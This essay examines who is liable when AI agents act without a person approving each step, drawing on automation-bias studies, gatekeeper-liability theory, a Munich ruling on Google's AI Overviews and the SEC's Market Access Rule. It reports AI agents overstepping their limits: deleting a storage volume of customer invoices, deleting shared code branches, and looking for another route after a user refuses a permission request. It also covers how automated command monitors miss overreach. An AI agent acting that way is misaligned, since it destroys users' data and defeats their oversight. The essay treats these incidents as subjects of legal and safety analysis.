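# Who is responsible when AI agents act without a person in between

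## What a person does between AI advice and action

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending orders, making payments or deleting files, rather than only advising a person. Agents raise a problem of liability, the law on who must answer for harm. When software only gave advice, a person had to carry it out and could decline. If an agent acts alone, nobody can decline before it acts. Courts and legislators then have to decide whether a company must provide a substitute for that person, and which company.

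Suppose an engineer at a small software firm asks an AI system how to cut the firm's cloud storage bill. The system recommends deleting a storage volume (a rented disk) and gives her the command. Before she runs it, she remembers that a colleague once moved customer invoices onto that disk. She writes to him, gets his answer the next morning and keeps the volume. Some months later, the firm gives an agent the password to its cloud account, and she types the same request. The agent picks the same volume and runs the deletion command itself, and the invoices are lost. The software company PocketOS suffered a real loss of this kind.

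While the system only advised, the engineer was a human relay, the person who receives an AI system's advice and decides whether to carry it out. She had an informal veto, because she could refuse, delay or question the action without needing a rule to give her that power. She also knew things that the command did not contain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on the design of approval prompts, makes the general point that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself. By waiting a night, she gave her colleague time to answer. If she had deleted the disk anyway, her employer and its customers would have known whom to ask for an explanation.

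Of what a person contributes between advice and action, knowledge of context seems the hardest to replace. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log of agent errors. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent started deleting the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on his own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic built a check in which a second AI model reviews each risky command before it runs. The check let through 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

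When a person ignores an AI's advice, the matter ends there, but an agent may keep trying after a refusal. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, agents are designed to look for another way forward when a user turns down a request. That is often useful, but if the user objected to the intended result and not just to one command, the agent may still try to achieve that result another way.

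### The companies around the agent

Several businesses had a part in the deletion, and the same roles recur wherever agents act.

| Party | What it does | In the storage example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the underlying AI model | The company whose model chose the volume |
| Agent platform | Runs the product in which the agent works | The coding tool where the engineer typed her request |
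| Tool provider | Carries out the action through its interface | The cloud host that erased the disk |
| Site platform | Runs the site on which an agent acts | A marketplace, had the agent gone on to order a new disk |
| Deployer | Sets the agent to work and gives it access | The software firm that handed over the password |

"Platform operator" covers both agent platforms and site platforms. One company can hold two roles. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and also runs Claude Code, a product in which those models write and execute software. How much a company can see depends on the role. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. For agents that customers built on Claude, the researchers saw only separate requests, which they could not reliably join into sessions. When one of those agents ordered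 a financial trade, the researchers could not tell whether the trade took place.

The agent itself is missing from the table because it is not a legal person. It cannot own money or be sued, so anyone it harms needs a person or a company to pursue. When Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and lost. In *AI and Liability*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) cites the case to argue that courts should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, just as they would a human employee who signs contracts in a company's name.

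That rule identifies the deployer as the first defendant, but it does not settle what the other companies in the table owe, and the facts may be hard to establish. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Farrar (*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, 2026) that one agent may split a task among thousands of subagents, making it hard for a human to reconstruct the chain of decisions. He and two colleagues propose sorting AI systems by the danger they pose and whether anyone can answer for them, as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves. The systems they class as wolves are dangerous and have no accountable owner.

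### How often the person caught the mistake

Having a person decide whether to act on a machine's advice was a weaker safeguard than it may seem in hindsight. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Much of the data on it comes from medicine.

The clearest experiment is one by Dratsch and colleagues, which the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious the image was. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms scored correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and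 from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. The setting was artificial, however, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to clinics.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong support made participants less accurate than they were unaided. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

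Evidence from real clinics is more encouraging. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases ended in unnecessary drug treatment. The article rightly treats this as evidence of automation bias, but it also implies that clinicians rejected the machine's reading in about three quarters of cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' referrals to specialists, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had its help and those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error, because the analysis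 compared notes and did not plant mistakes.

Many coding agents still ask for a person's approval before acting, but the person no longer carries out the action. The agent proposes a command, the product shows a permission prompt, and the user approves or rejects it, often with little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of these designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper also examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt had given too little information (some reports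 involved both).

The largest body of data on approvals comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in defending its product. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. The settings users choose are better evidence. By the company's count, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions against interpreting such habits as growing trust, since fatigue and pressure to deliver would produce the same behavior.

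To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so an engineer protecting her employer's invoices would probably do better, but the decline over a session is harder to explain by the testers' lack of stakes.

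When Claude Code asks users to approve a plan instead of a single command, they reject 39% of the plans. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people will read a proposal and refuse it when they can understand it and such requests are rare.

Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, the share of sessions in which users approved everything automatically rose from about 20% among newcomers to over 40% by their 750th session, while interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is sensible for most work, but an interruption can't restore a disk the agent has already erased. The same study estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions on the company's public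 interface were irreversible.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, so many users now see no approval prompt unless they ask for one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. On these numbers, an automated check doesn't have to be very good to improve on a person who routinely clicks to approve. It would have to be much better to match a careful engineer who knows what is on the disk, and even a very accurate checking model cannot be held responsible for a loss.

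### The nearest human takes the blame

A person can still be held responsible for a loss after losing most of the control that justified holding them responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human operator takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers.

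One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Newspapers reported human error. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots in control, and they failed to recover from a stall. News coverage again focused on the crew, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that aircraft model.

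A US aviation regulation likewise makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If it does and the handover still goes badly, the standards leave only the pilot to blame. Elish describes this style of certification as partly a liability shield.

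Elish does not think this happens with every automated system. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses, the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the public heard of it only after months of inquiry. Elish is also writing about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability. Her cases are a handful of famous accidents, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how often. Still, permission prompts seem to fit the pattern well, because a user who clicks "approve" on an opaque line of code has exercised very little control but has left a record of consent.

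### "Users can check for themselves"

In 2026 a German court had to decide whether an AI supplier could defend itself on the ground that a person stands between the AI's output and any action. Two Munich publishing companies had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. A search for one of their names with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced a summary that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and other shady practices. The system had confused the companies with unrelated businesses.

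Google replied that it was merely displaying other people's information and should be liable only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I (LG München I, 2026) rejected both arguments. The court found that the summary was Google's own statement, because none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other businesses. People who make a statement normally remain responsible for it even if a reader could disprove it by further research. German courts had long said the same about newspaper front pages, which many people read without opening the paper. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and check every link.

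Another problem with the defence was that careful readers could protect themselves from a false summary, but the publishers it harmed had no control over how carefully people read. The publishers could not sue the linked websites either, since those sites had never made the claims. LG München I concluded that Google's narrower standard would leave a gap in the publishers' protection, and noted that Google could have compared its summary with the sources.

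The decision is an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat most of the disputed claims. The court did not require proof of fault and awarded no damages. Google announced an appeal (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters, 2026) and repeated in a statement to The Decoder that people can "dig deeper and verify" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Other German courts have moved in the same direction under different statutes. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. An appeal to the Federal Court of Justice has been admitted in the Hamm case.

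If a supplier cannot excuse itself by saying that a reader might have checked its output, it can hardly do so when there was no reader. But the Munich reasoning depends on Google having composed the harmful statement itself, and a cloud host that erases a disk on a valid command composes nothing. German law would treat the host, if at all, as an indirect contributor to someone else's wrong. Search engines bear that kind of responsibility only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. In the storage example, nobody could have sent that warning before the disk was erased.

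## When the law makes a third party stop someone else's wrong

To hold the cloud host responsible, a court would need a different ground from the one in Munich. It would have to find that the host could have stopped a loss someone else was about to cause. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) named this gatekeeper liability and defined it as the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, though they are neither mainly responsible for it nor its main beneficiaries. A bar, for example, must refuse to serve a seventeen-year-old or risk losing its licence. The law targets the bar because inspectors can watch a few hundred bars more easily than every teenager in town.

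Kraakman contrasted gatekeepers with whistleblowers, who reveal a wrong to someone else instead of withholding their support. Cunningham (2007) explains in *Beyond Liability* that an auditor who cannot persuade a client to correct its accounts may resign without telling the authorities. The law always requires gatekeepers to monitor, but does not always require them to report. If the wrong later comes to light, they may be liable for the wrong itself as well as for their silence.

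This difference matters more for AI agents than for company accounts. A fraud can run for years, so reporting it midway still saves money, but an agent can erase a disk in a second, and reporting that helps only later customers. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) supports a proposal that gatekeepers report their suspicions to regulators, as banks do under money-laundering rules. Such reports might help a regulator find an agent product that misbehaves across many customers, but they could not replace the power to refuse.

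Kraakman also distinguished "bouncers" from "chaperones". Bouncers keep wrongdoers out of a market, usually by checking something simple, such as a drinker's age. Chaperones have a continuing relationship with the people they watch, so they can notice trouble as it develops and step in. An online shop that turns away every unidentified agent acts as a bouncer, while the provider of a coding product could act as a chaperone by following an agent through a whole session. The chaperone can learn much more about what the user wanted, but it depends on that user's fees.

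### Employers, manufacturers and gatekeepers

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The usual justification is that the employer directs the work and profits from it. Schneier borrows this rule in proposing to treat an agent like a human employee of its deployer. A cloud host does not direct the agent, and it earns only a storage fee from the agent's work.

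Product liability falls on a manufacturer whose defective product causes harm. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive now counts software as a product and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The Frankfurt law professor Langenbucher (2026) writes in *AI Gatekeepers* that people can sue under the directive for death, injury and damage to property, including lost data. Judges must presume a defect or a causal link where proving either would be excessively difficult. A company whose AI system picks the wrong disk may therefore face a claim about its own product. The host's deletion command, however, worked as its designers intended, and the complaint against the host is that it let the deletion go ahead.

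Product liability and gatekeeper liability can overlap in practice, because a customer could argue that a deletion command with no waiting period is itself a badly designed product. Lichtman (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, groups product liability with the rules that hold car owners liable for accidents caused by people they lend the car to, and landlords liable if they take too few precautions against crime. The label still affects what the victim has to prove. She must show a defect if she sues a manufacturer, or that the defendant had the power to refuse and a duty to use it if she sues a gatekeeper.

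### Kraakman's conditions, applied to agents

Kraakman did not think the law should recruit everyone who could help. He argued that gatekeeping is likely to succeed only under four conditions:

1. Serious misconduct occurs that practicable penalties cannot deter.
2. Potential gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whichever other suppliers they could turn to.
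4. Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Fines and prison sentences can't deter software, but they can deter the person or company that deployed it. A business that has to pay for the harm its agent causes will choose a better agent, restrict its access and keep backups. The firm in the storage example had reason to protect its own invoices even without the threat of a penalty. If every deployer could be found, could pay and could control its agent, the law might not need to involve anyone else.

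Many deployers will fall short on at least one of these points. A two-person company can deploy an agent that could cause a loss a thousand times larger than the company's assets, and the threat of a judgment it could never pay will do little to deter it. Other deployers may be anonymous or abroad. Hamdani's *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* describes how the relative anonymity of internet users led plaintiffs and law enforcers to pursue service providers instead. Some deployers will take every sensible precaution and still learn of an action only after the agent has finished it. Money may also be a poor remedy, as when a patient dies. In these cases, a gatekeeper can add to the protection that the deployer's own liability provides. Where the deployer can pay and knows its own business best, making the host liable as well mostly changes who pays.

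A theory of misconduct is also hard to apply to agents because an agent that deletes the wrong disk has had something closer to an accident. A fraudster wants to get past the gatekeeper and will pay to do so, while the deployer of a mistaken agent would usually thank the host for stopping it. This should make gatekeeping easier, since the deployer has no reason to hide anything from the host.

A company may also have its own reasons to refuse. The traditional view was that an auditor or investment bank with many clients would not risk its reputation for one of them. Partnoy's *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* questions this. Scholars who support gatekeeper liability assume that a company selling shares will not disclose everything it should just to protect its reputation. Partnoy asks why concern for reputation should be enough for the bank it hires, which also weighs short-term gains from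 a false assurance against long-term damage to its name. Langenbucher adds that for many kinds of gatekeeper, the market cannot reliably detect a failure even afterwards.

A cloud host has some commercial reason to protect its customers' data, but less to protect strangers. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025) lists the many harms that reach beyond a platform among the factors an up-to-date economic analysis must consider. Even a customer may blame the model, or herself for approving the command, instead of the host.

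Refusal is of little use if the agent can get the same thing elsewhere. A company that dislikes its auditor can hire another, which weakens the auditor's position. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes a stronger arrangement, in which US agencies require large firms to police the businesses that depend on them. The Federal Trade Commission sued Google and Amazon to make them monitor third parties for privacy violations and in-app purchases by children. The consumer finance regulator ordered American Express and others to monitor independent debt collectors and call centres for deceptive practices. A small business may not survive losing a partner this large, so it cannot easily switch to a more lenient one.

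Companies around an agent differ in the same way. A user whose model refuses a task can try a competitor's model or run one on her own machine, but only the company that holds a disk can erase it. If that company blocks a deletion command, the agent may look for another way to get the same result, as coding agents do after a refusal. The block therefore achieves very little if the company accepts another command with the same effect.

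Detecting the harmful action at reasonable cost is probably the hardest condition to meet. A bar can check a customer's date of birth, but a cloud host sees a correctly written deletion command with a valid password, and most such commands are harmless. The fact that would identify a harmful one may exist only in a colleague's memory. The host could still use crude signs to pick out deletions for a second look, such as whether a backup exists and whether any program has read the disk this week.

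### Strict liability or negligence

Once legislators have chosen a gatekeeper, they have to decide when it must pay damages. Strict liability makes it pay for every harmful action it lets through, however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care.

Langenbucher sets out law-and-economics scholars' case for strict liability for gatekeepers. Victims have no contract with the gatekeeper, so they cannot have signed away their claims. They may also be more willing to sue than the gatekeeper's own client, who might prefer to spare an accomplice. Under strict liability, judges do not have to work out what reasonable care would have been. US securities law comes close to strict liability for underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares to investors.

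Partnoy objects to the negligence rule because a bank or law firm that can defend itself by proving diligence will spend money on building that defence, and the two sides will spend more arguing over it later. He mentions Aurora Foods, whose managers allegedly disabled the accounting software and created a second set of books to fool the auditors. That fraud would have been very costly for any gatekeeper to uncover, so he sees negligible social value in litigating over the auditors' efforts.

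The scheme he proposed in 2001 has no diligence defence. Each gatekeeper agrees in advance to pay a stated percentage of what the company selling the shares has to pay for fraud, subject to a legal minimum of perhaps 1% to 5%. A bank that had agreed to 10% would owe $10 million if the company settled for $100 million, however careful the bank had been. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, later proposed that gatekeepers should also act as insurers, but that what each one owes should be capped at a multiple of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client.

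The choice between these limits would matter for agents. Suppose a small firm pays its cloud host $2,000 a year and its agent causes a $5 million loss. If Coffee's multiple were ten, the host would owe at most $20,000. Under Partnoy's scheme, a host that had agreed to 10% would owe $500,000. Coffee's cap would keep prices low for inexpensive services, but it would leave most of a large loss with the victim.

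Strict liability can also hurt honest customers. Hamdani (2003) points out in *Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers will raise their prices to cover their exposure. If they cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones, they will charge everyone for the average risk. The higher price may drive out only the law-abiding clients, presumably because the dishonest ones make enough from fraud to cover it. But Hamdani also expects liability to make gatekeepers monitor their clients and prevent misconduct, so the outcome depends partly on how well they can do that. According to Langenbucher, Hamdani considers negligence the best rule if regulators are perfectly informed.

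Similarly, a firm that keeps backups and gives its AI agent a narrowly limited password would pay the same surcharge as a firm that does neither, unless their cloud host can tell them apart. The host is better placed to do so than an auditor facing a fraudster, because it issues the passwords and often stores the backups.

Courts and legislators have mostly kept to a negligence standard. In 1931 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Neither the United States nor Germany has made auditors strictly liable to investors, even after the accounting frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Germany raised the limit on auditors' liability to the companies that hire them, but gave investors no new right to sue. The United States created a body to supervise auditors and barred them from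 selling some consulting services to the companies they audit.

Cunningham argues that the threat of liability can discourage gatekeepers from taking on a task, because they fear that showing they can perform it will make them liable for failing at it. Auditors, for example, have long resisted taking on the job of detecting fraud. A cloud host would have the same reason not to build a tool that spots suspicious deletions. Cunningham proposes rewarding gatekeepers who do the job well, in addition to punishing those who fail.

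### The price of blocking harmless actions

The closest precedent for policing agents at scale is internet regulation. Zittrain (2006) argues in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* that American regulators could regulate the internet lightly because they could compel gatekeepers to help. Companies that carried, hosted or indexed other people's content could often cut off access to the worst of it or identify the wrongdoers. Zittrain expected software developers to be the next gatekeepers as central points of control disappeared, and agent platforms are now in roughly that position.

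Lichtman and Posner (2004) questioned why internet service providers should be largely immune from liability when viruses and other malicious code spread through their networks. The providers were a reasonable target under Kraakman's conditions, because people who write viruses are hard to find and unlikely to be able to pay for the damage, while every infected machine reaches the internet through a provider's network.

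The main objection to such duties is that they lead to over-blocking. The digital rights group CDT (2012) warned that the threat of liability leads intermediaries to block even legal content and makes them less willing to host what users write. Thompson (2015), in *Beyond Gatekeeping*, would expect intermediaries to make responsible efforts rather than be perfect, much as the law allows journalists to make mistakes if they tried responsibly to avoid them.

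An example with invented figures shows how over-blocking arises. Suppose one agent action in 1,000 is harmful and costs $50,000, so the expected harm is $50 per action. A check that costs $10 per action catches 80% of the harmful actions, preventing an average of $40 of harm per action. It also wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions, each worth $1,000 to the user, so users lose about $20 per action. Society gains about $10 per action overall. That gain disappears if the check wrongly blocks about 3% of harmless actions, and at 4% society loses about $10 per action.

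Suppose also that the gatekeeper earns $1 for each action it carries out.

| Effect of running the check, per action | 2% wrongly blocked | 4% wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | +$40 | +$40 |
| Cost of the check | −$10 | −$10 |
| Harmless actions lost | −$20 | −$40 |
| **Net effect on society** | **+$10** | **−$10** |
| Profit of a strictly liable gatekeeper | +$30 | +$30 |
| Profit of a gatekeeper with no liability | −$10 | −$10 |

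A strictly liable gatekeeper saves $40 in damages by spending $10 on the check. Wrongful blocks cost it only a few cents in lost fees, because the user bears the rest of the loss. It therefore runs the check as readily at 4% as at 2%. A gatekeeper with no liability never runs the check, even at 2%, when society would benefit, because it would be spending the $10 to protect other people.

Under strict liability, the gatekeeper could not keep its fee at $1. Even with the check, it would expect to pay $10 in damages for the harmful actions it misses, plus $10 for checking. It would have to leave the business or charge a little over $20, the kind of price increase Hamdani predicted. At that price, a wrongful block would cost the gatekeeper about $20, still far less than the $1,000 it would cost the user.

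Competition could correct some of this. At the 4% rate, users would be about $10 per action better off with a company that skipped the check, charged $50 and paid for all the harm. But they would have to know each company's error rate before choosing, and the company would have to be able to pay large claims.

Negligence gives the right result at both error rates if the court counts all the costs. At 2%, the court would find a company careless for skipping the check, and the prospect of paying $50 an action in damages would make the company run it. At 4%, the court would excuse the company for not checking. But the victim of a harmful action is the one who sues, and the users whose harmless actions the check would have blocked are not in court. A judge who compares only the $10 cost with the $40 of prevented harm will require the check at 4% too.

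The result also changes if the company pauses the action and asks a person to confirm it. A mistaken pause might cost the user $5 of her time instead of $1,000. Then even the 4% check would gain society about $30 per action if people always answered correctly, and about $10 if they approved half of the harmful actions. If they rejected only 13.6% of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's hired testers did, the check would lose society about $5 per action.

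### When several companies could stop the same action

Most of this theory deals with a single gatekeeper. Tuch (2010) pointed out in *Multiple Gatekeepers* that a large transaction usually involves several, including lawyers, investment bankers and accountants, who depend on one another and together form a web of protection. He noted in his later article that such a web can have gaps and overlaps.

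The same figures show how both can happen with agents. Suppose an agent platform and a cloud host can each run the 2% check, and they split any damages equally. If neither checks, each expects to pay $25 an action. If only the host checks, it pays $15, including the cost of the check, and the platform pays $5. If both check and their errors are unrelated, each pays $11. So each company would rather leave the checking to the other, but would check if it expected the other not to. When neither knows what the other is doing, they may both check or both skip the check.

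Adding a second check here would turn the $10 gain from one check into a loss of more than $11. Together the two checks would catch 96% of harmful actions, but they would also block nearly 4% of harmless ones and cost almost twice as much to run as one. So dividing the damages fairly is not enough, and somebody also has to decide which company does the checking. The companies could agree on this by contract, or a regulator could decide, as US securities regulators did when they made brokers check the orders that machines send.

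### Firms that certify and firms that carry out actions

Langenbucher argues against strict liability for a different kind of AI gatekeeper: the auditors, consultants and testing bodies that certify whether an AI system complies with the law. AI researchers do not agree on what "fairness" or "explainability" means, whereas accountants broadly agree on what makes a company a "going concern". The laws are also new, vague and still changing, so certifiers may have to guess what standard a court will later apply to them. They usually test for one thing, such as bias, and have limited access to the model and its data, but the public is likely to read the certificate as approval of the whole product. In her summary for an Oxford law blog, she predicts that strictly liable certifiers would face lawsuits they could not reasonably defend and would respond by monitoring excessively.

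The PIP breast implant scandal shows how uncertain a certifier's liability already is under ordinary negligence law. PIP, a French manufacturer, filled its implants with industrial silicone. The German company TÜV Rheinland had carried out the assessments that PIP needed to sell them in the EU. A patient argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such certifiers had no general duty to inspect devices, read business records or make unannounced visits (which EU rules now require), and it left their liability to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct.

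Langenbucher would require certifiers to publish their methods, issue short certificates of the results and follow rules on independence from clients, instead of holding them strictly liable. She also observes that new certification firms have little reputation to lose and may rationally give clients overly positive certificates. That seems a better argument for liability than against it. Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, want enforcers to stop being lenient with companies that relied on outside experts unless those experts face a meaningful threat of liability, or at least transparency.

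Much of Langenbucher's case rests on how far a certifier is from the eventual harm, and that part may not apply to firms that execute actions. A certifier may examine a system months before it injures anyone, whereas a cloud host or a bank handles the particular action and can refuse it. The host also controls its own interface and can delay a deletion or keep a copy for a week, so it may be the company that can avoid the loss at the lowest cost. People are also less likely to dispute whether a disk is gone than whether a model is fair.

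The parties may well argue about whether anyone wanted something deleted, and the host knows as little about that as a certifier does. Customers would probably also assume that a host that checks some deletions checks them all. Langenbucher's worry about excessive monitoring applies equally to over-blocking by hosts. Her argument therefore does not rule out strict liability for firms that execute actions, but it gives no reason to impose it.

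Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, supports strict liability for "execution failures" in financial and legal AI, alongside a heightened duty of care. A broker that sells 1,000 shares when the order was for 100 has failed to execute the order properly. It can avoid liability for such failures by following orders accurately, without guessing what customers meant or blocking any orders. If it accurately carries out a ruinous order, it has not failed in this sense. Holding it liable anyway would be true gatekeeper liability, which leads brokers to block legitimate orders as well.

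Chan (2026) also reaches a conditional answer for medicine in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*. The best rule may be strict liability, negligence, no liability or one of several intermediate rules, depending on what the available records can show about who contributed to an injury.

### Five tests for a gatekeeper

Kraakman's conditions help decide whether a whole scheme of gatekeeper liability is worthwhile. Five narrower questions, adapted from his conditions but not formulated by him, are easier to use for comparing particular companies around an agent.

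1. Does the company see the action before it takes effect?
2. Can it stop the action?
3. Can it tell harmful actions from harmless ones at an acceptable cost, including the cost of wrongful blocks?
4. Is it impossible, or at least difficult, for the agent or its user to bypass the company?
5. Does the company have a reason to act, and the means to pay if it fails?

The questions about whether a company can see an action and tell whether it is harmful come from Kraakman's condition about detection. The questions about whether it can stop the action and whether it can be bypassed come from his condition about reliable prevention. The question about reasons to act differs slightly from his approach. He treated weak private incentives as grounds for imposing liability, whereas the test accepts either a commercial or a legal reason, because both can make a company act. The test also adds the means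 to pay, because a company with no assets has little to fear from a judgment, and the victim may need somebody solvent if the deployer has no money.

A court or legislator should first consider whether penalties fail to deter the wrongdoer, as Kraakman requires. The list omits this requirement because it concerns the deployer. If the deployer can pay and can control its agent, a gatekeeper may be unnecessary.

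A company can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. The cloud host in the storage example received the command before the disk was erased, could have refused it, and was the only company able to erase that disk. But it had no way of knowing that the firm still needed the invoices.

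## Brokers who must check the orders that machines send

Checking orders is easier for a stockbroker than checking customers' activity is for a cloud host, because many dangerous share orders look wrong from their size or price alone. For much of the twentieth century, customers telephoned a broker to buy shares, and the broker's staff passed the order to an exchange. If someone who usually bought 100 shares asked for 100,000, an employee could ask whether the customer meant it.

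Electronic trading removed that employee from the process. A firm that belongs to a US exchange must be registered as a broker, which trades for customers, or a dealer, which trades for itself. The firm's orders carry its own identifying code. By 2010, brokers were letting hedge funds and other fast traders send orders under the broker's code. Some of those orders still went through the broker's computers, while others went straight to the exchange. With "naked" or unfiltered access, nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange.

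The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned naked access with Rule 15c3-5, also called the Market Access Rule. In its explanation of the rule, the SEC (2010) cited an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of daily trading in US shares. The broker was legally responsible for every trade under its code, but it might not know what a customer's program was doing and might be unable to stop it. In an SEC press release (2010), chairman Mary Schapiro compared this to giving your car keys to an unlicensed friend and letting him drive alone.

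The SEC calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes. Smaller accidents had already happened. In September 2008, mistaken orders from a single firm drove Google's share price down by as much as 93%. A year later, Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after a broker that traded through it went far over its credit limits.

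### What the rule requires

The rule covers every broker or dealer that can send orders to an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private electronic market), about 1,375 firms by the SEC's estimate. It applies to a firm's own trades as well as its customers'. Some private markets also admit traders who are not brokers, and the broker that runs such a market must check their orders.

Each broker must set a credit limit for every customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and its systems must reject orders that would exceed them. The limits apply to orders as they are entered. Some firms asked to count only completed trades, but the SEC refused because a fast program can build up a large exposure before the results come back. A broker may count an order at less than its full value if its models show that few such orders lead to trades. In the SEC's example of a runaway program,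 each order was worth $6,000. If the broker counted each order in full, a $1 million limit would have stopped the program after 166 orders, or about a sixth of a second.

The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of bounds or they seem to repeat earlier orders. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. The broker can catch this by comparing the order with the current share price, without knowing why the customer wants the shares. When firms objected that they might reject genuine orders as duplicates, the SEC replied that the controls only had to be "reasonably designed" and could take account of each customer's habits.

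Brokers must also run legal checks, blocking trades that a customer is not allowed to make and keeping unauthorised people out of their trading systems. Their surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, but can look for fraud and manipulation later. So the rule requires instant checks where a computer can apply a clear test, and allows more time for questions that need judgment.

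The broker must keep all these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may buy its software from an independent supplier, or use an exchange's, but only the broker may decide on changes to the settings. It cannot use a system that the customer built or runs, since the customer would then be policing itself. Through a written contract, it may assign some of the legal checks to another registered broker that knows the end customer better, but it remains responsible for them. The permission prompts in Claude Code would not meet this standard, because the people they are meant to protect can switch them off.

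The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Several firms wanted a compliance officer to sign instead, but the SEC insisted on the chief executive so that the most senior person in the firm would have to take an interest.

### Why the SEC chose brokers

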